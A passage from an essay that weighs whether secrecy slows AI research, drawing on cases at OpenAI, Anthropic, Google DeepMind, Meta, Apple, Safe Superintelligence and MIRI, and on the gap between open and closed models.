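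OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and it was far better at mathematics and programming than the company's earlier models. So a company can finish an important and fairly exploratory project with tenting in place. But if McKay's date is right, the strictest rules came after the main idea, as they did with stealth aircraft. By November 2023, when Reuters reported on an earlier stage of the work, then called Q*, some people at OpenAI already thought it was a breakthrough.

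The secrecy also didn't last long. Reuters published the codename two months before OpenAI released the preview. About four months after the preview, DeepSeek released its model with a paper explaining how it was trained. We don't know whether rivals would have caught up sooner if OpenAI had explained its method, or whether OpenAI would have finished sooner if more of its staff had been able to help.

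### Anthropic's compute multipliers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the company's secrecy policy in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Anthropic's researchers had found ways to make training more efficient, which he called "compute multipliers" because they have the same effect as owning more computers. The company told employees about a multiplier only if they needed to know, so very few could leak all of them, though more could leak one. Amodei compared this policy to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work, and said Anthropic had introduced it over the previous few months.

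He argued that a company of 1,000 people where everyone knows every secret is bound to contain both a leaker and a spy. The arithmetic supports him. If one employee in 200 would leak, the chance of at least one leaker in a group of 1,000 is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. For a group of 20 it is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 percent.

Amodei said some of these secrets were as short as a one-line equation, which makes them hard to protect without compartments. He also admitted a foreign government could steal Anthropic's finished model if it made this its top priority. Compartments would still be of some use after such a theft, because the thief would have the model but not the methods for training the next one.

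He didn't mention any harm to research. Anthropic had only about 150 employees then, he said, and in a company that small, people can usually find the colleagues whose help they need. It is much larger now, and he has not given a comparable public account of how the policy works at that size.

Anthropic has done very well since 2023. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, August 2026) named it and OpenAI as the companies to which Google had lost the most ground. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict what their own researchers know, so this kind of secrecy doesn't keep an AI company from doing well, but it might still slow one down. If all the leading companies restrict their staff in similar ways, each could lose a month a year to it without falling behind the others.

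### Fewer and later papers

Google DeepMind's best-known restrictions are on publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which excerpts the interviews, mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today.

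Some of the withheld work was embarrassing rather than valuable. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company held back results showing Google's models doing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Google's staff could presumably still read all this, so customers and outside researchers lost more than the company did.

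The embargo is a poor explanation for how well Google has done since, because Google's standing has risen and fallen while its publication policy stayed roughly the same. Gemini 3 beat all its rivals in late 2025, more than six months after the reports of stricter rules. By August 2026 Google had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and its strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 has since put Google back among the leaders.

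DeepMind engineers gave Nolan other reasons for the bad year. Three of them blamed the company for not making coding a priority in the summer of 2025, when it was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. They also described 60-hour weeks and burnout, and none of the people Nolan quotes blames secrecy.

Google was losing researchers too, which bears on LeCun's claim that secretive companies struggle to hire good scientists. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini and co-invented the transformer, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of aggressive offers, frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich when the smaller companies went public. Neither company is known for publishing its best training methods, so secrecy didn't stop these scientists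 from joining, though they may have disliked it.

New publication rules at Meta upset Yann LeCun, who co-founded its FAIR laboratory. The Information reported in 2025 that Meta had added another review before FAIR could publish. The company wanted FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time on papers that might help competitors. That September, LeCun told colleagues that perhaps he should quit as chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* says he was also reacting to Meta's choice of somebody else as chief scientist of its new superintelligence group. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented anyone from publishing, according to Heise's *FAIR*. LeCun has since left Meta, and he made his 2026 remarks about secretive companies soon after losing this dispute.

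Meta was also trying to work with fewer people. Its TBD Lab, which Fortune (2025) put at about 50 members, included many of the researchers Meta had recruited from rivals by offering them huge pay. In October 2025 the company cut about 600 other jobs from its AI division. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) quotes a memo in which Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, wrote that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

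Johnson would have agreed with Wang that a small team needs fewer conversations. It needs fewer because each person already knows most of what is going on. Compartmentalisation also reduces conversations, but only by forbidding them, and the team's members may need more. Meta's models had overtaken Google's on the Artificial Analysis index by August 2026. The reorganisation and the expensive recruits may both have helped.

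Apple tried strict secrecy earlier. Its AI researchers published almost nothing until December 2016, when Ruslan Salakhutdinov, its new head of AI research, announced that they could publish. Their first paper appeared within weeks. It described a way to make computer-generated training images look more realistic and shared the best paper award at a leading computer vision conference the next year. They must have done most of that work under the old rules, so the ban on publishing had not prevented good research. Lifting the ban also did not turn Apple into a leader in AI. In March 2025, more than eight years after its researchers began to publish, Apple had to postpone a promised improvement to its voice assistant, Siri.

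### What outsiders can no longer read

AI start-ups now publish little, according to a news story from the journal Science that Roughly Daily reproduced in August 2026. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues identified 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. For more than half of them, they found no papers with someone from the company as first or last author. Together the companies produced about one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025.

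The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which are now the usual way to announce a model. It also includes many companies that sell AI products and never intended to do science. The figures for OpenAI are better evidence. It received nearly 40 percent of the study's citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers.

Large companies also publish less than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of experimental papers with an author from industry had fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also reports a decline in industry-funded papers after 2020, but cautions that companies may have moved to quicker and cheaper ways of announcing results. The timing is another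 reason for some caution about blaming secrecy, because the decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made competition much fiercer.

AI companies have a reason to publish less, because explaining a training method mostly helps their competitors. A drug company can publish a discovery and still charge for it. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla, who studies AI ethics at the University of Alberta, told Science that he doubted anyone was paying Google for it.

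The loss matters more when the hidden work is about safety. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that companies should withhold some results, such as those that would also help people do harm. But it argues that outsiders currently can't tell these cases from ordinary hoarding, and it calls for better ways to share the rest. A safety method that one company keeps to itself can't make another company's model safer, and this loss would not appear in the first company's own results.

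### Two years of silence

Safe Superintelligence has taken external secrecy further than any other well-known AI company. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it with two colleagues in June 2024. The company promised to have one goal and one product and to ignore the race to release models. In 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, with no product and no revenue. Calcalist reported that employees did not name the company on LinkedIn and that its Tel Aviv office had no sign.

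Safe Superintelligence (SSI) published no research in its first two years, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) reported that August. The article collected rumours that the company's first model was about to appear. Martin Casado, a partner at a venture capital firm that had invested in SSI, said he had just been given access to a new model that would be the year's most important release, but he didn't say whose it was. Late that month the model was still only a rumour, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion.

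Sutskever's company would be a valuable test of whether secrecy stifles innovation if outsiders could see its results. He has said that AI is returning to an "age of research," after several years in which companies made progress mainly by training larger models on more data. If he is right, his staff are doing the kind of exploratory work that LeCun thinks needs the whole scientific community. But we would expect two years of silence both from a group protecting a great discovery and from one that had found nothing. Investors have praised the company, but they have a financial interest in it.

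Even if Safe Superintelligence succeeded, it would be hard to credit secrecy. The company has one of the most accomplished researchers in the field and billions of dollars. In July 2026 it also gained access to Nvidia's newest computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Its focus on a single goal could also help, and a company can focus that way without hiding its research. Almost nothing is public about whether its researchers keep secrets from one another.

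### A research institute stops publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that worked for many years on how to keep an AI system much more capable than people from causing a catastrophe. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default," meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them.

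MIRI's case is a better test of exploratory research than o1 because MIRI had no product to build. It described its aim as "deconfusion," meaning becoming less confused about basic ideas until it could ask sensible technical questions.

Import AI (2018) summarises MIRI's two main reasons for the policy. MIRI expected to work faster if its researchers didn't have to explain their results or justify their intuitions to a wide audience. It also feared that some of its ideas would help others build more capable AI. The first reason is unusual, since most organisations treat secrecy as a burden they accept for protection. Some readers found it persuasive, including a commenter on *On MIRI's new research directions* who thought the policy sensible because hard research depends on being able to ignore distractions.

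Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's turn to secrecy was useful if only because it would produce data about the consequences. The first data came in December 2020, when MIRI reported limited progress in the research it had been most excited about and said its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to feel that their past research on the problem had failed. By the time of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute was turning from technical research to policy and public outreach.

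MIRI had predicted that privacy would speed up its research, but the research went slowly. This counts against the prediction, though less than it seems to, because the work might have gone even more slowly in public. MIRI also had a small staff working on an extremely difficult problem, and its leaders may have chosen the wrong approach. Meanwhile, the most capable AI systems were built on large neural networks, which were not the subject of MIRI's earlier theoretical work.

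The work MIRI continued to publish offers a rough comparison with the research it kept private. MIRI made an exception for one outside researcher it supported, after the two agreed that the research should stay public. Its own staff also published several theoretical papers between 2018 and 2021. Other people could read and build on this work, but it didn't solve MIRI's central problem either, which makes it harder to blame secrecy for the failure of the private research.

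MIRI's rules also kept some researchers from knowing which secret projects existed, and former staff and supporters later argued online about those rules. Defenders pointed out that intelligence agencies do the same. But an intelligence officer usually knows what information he is looking for. MIRI's researchers were still working out what their question was, so they were the people most likely to benefit from a chance conversation with a colleague.

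Whatever caused MIRI's failure, its secrecy keeps outsiders from examining most of the research. They don't know which ideas MIRI tried or why it gave them up, so someone else may now spend years on the same dead ends.

### Do closed companies slow themselves down?

LeCun says that secrecy slows down whoever practises it. Competition between open and closed AI models looks like a way to test this claim. Anyone can download an open-weight model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts how OpenAI and much of the industry stopped releasing models this way from GPT-3 onwards, and finds that open-weight models have since narrowed the gap with the best closed ones.

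By early 2026 the gap was only about three or four months, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The Science story that Roughly Daily reproduced that summer calls Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, one of the strongest open models to date.

Closed companies are still ahead of open ones, so secrecy can't have done them terrible damage. But computing power alone could explain a three-month lead. If the amount used to train the best models grows fourfold every year, it grows by a factor of 4^(1/4), or about 1.4, in three months. A closed company with 1.4 times as much computing power as its open rival would then be three months ahead even if both used the same methods.

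A critic can use this calculation as evidence against secrecy. If the closed company has four times as much computing power, it ought to be a full year ahead rather than three months. Perhaps it lost the other nine months because its researchers couldn't talk to one another or get help from outside. Nobody outside the companies knows their computing budgets well enough to say how much time was lost, if any.

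The open developers might also have had help. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, an essay from July 2026, points out that somebody has to pay for hardware, electricity and failed experiments. If the accusations of distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp." The Chinese government may be subsidising some of them, though the essay says this is partly speculation. A developer that learns from a rival's answers can follow closely without better ideas, but it will have trouble getting ahead.

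Closed companies also benefit from research that others publish. Ioannidis and colleagues found that Chinese companies consistently published more papers than American ones, and researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic can read these papers as easily as Overholser read Ufimtsev's work. If every developer stopped publishing, the closed companies would lose some of this help.

Such estimates may also understate the real lead, because outsiders can compare only the models they can use, and a closed company may have a stronger one that it hasn't released. If a company spends two months testing a finished model for safety before releasing it, these estimates make its research look two months slower than it is.

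These comparisons don't show how much tenting hinders research, because a company can give away its model and still restrict its staff. Heise notes that Meta calls its Llama models open source but has not said what data it trained them on. DeepSeek has published its models and many of its methods, but its employees have reportedly had to hand over their passports, according to The Decoder.
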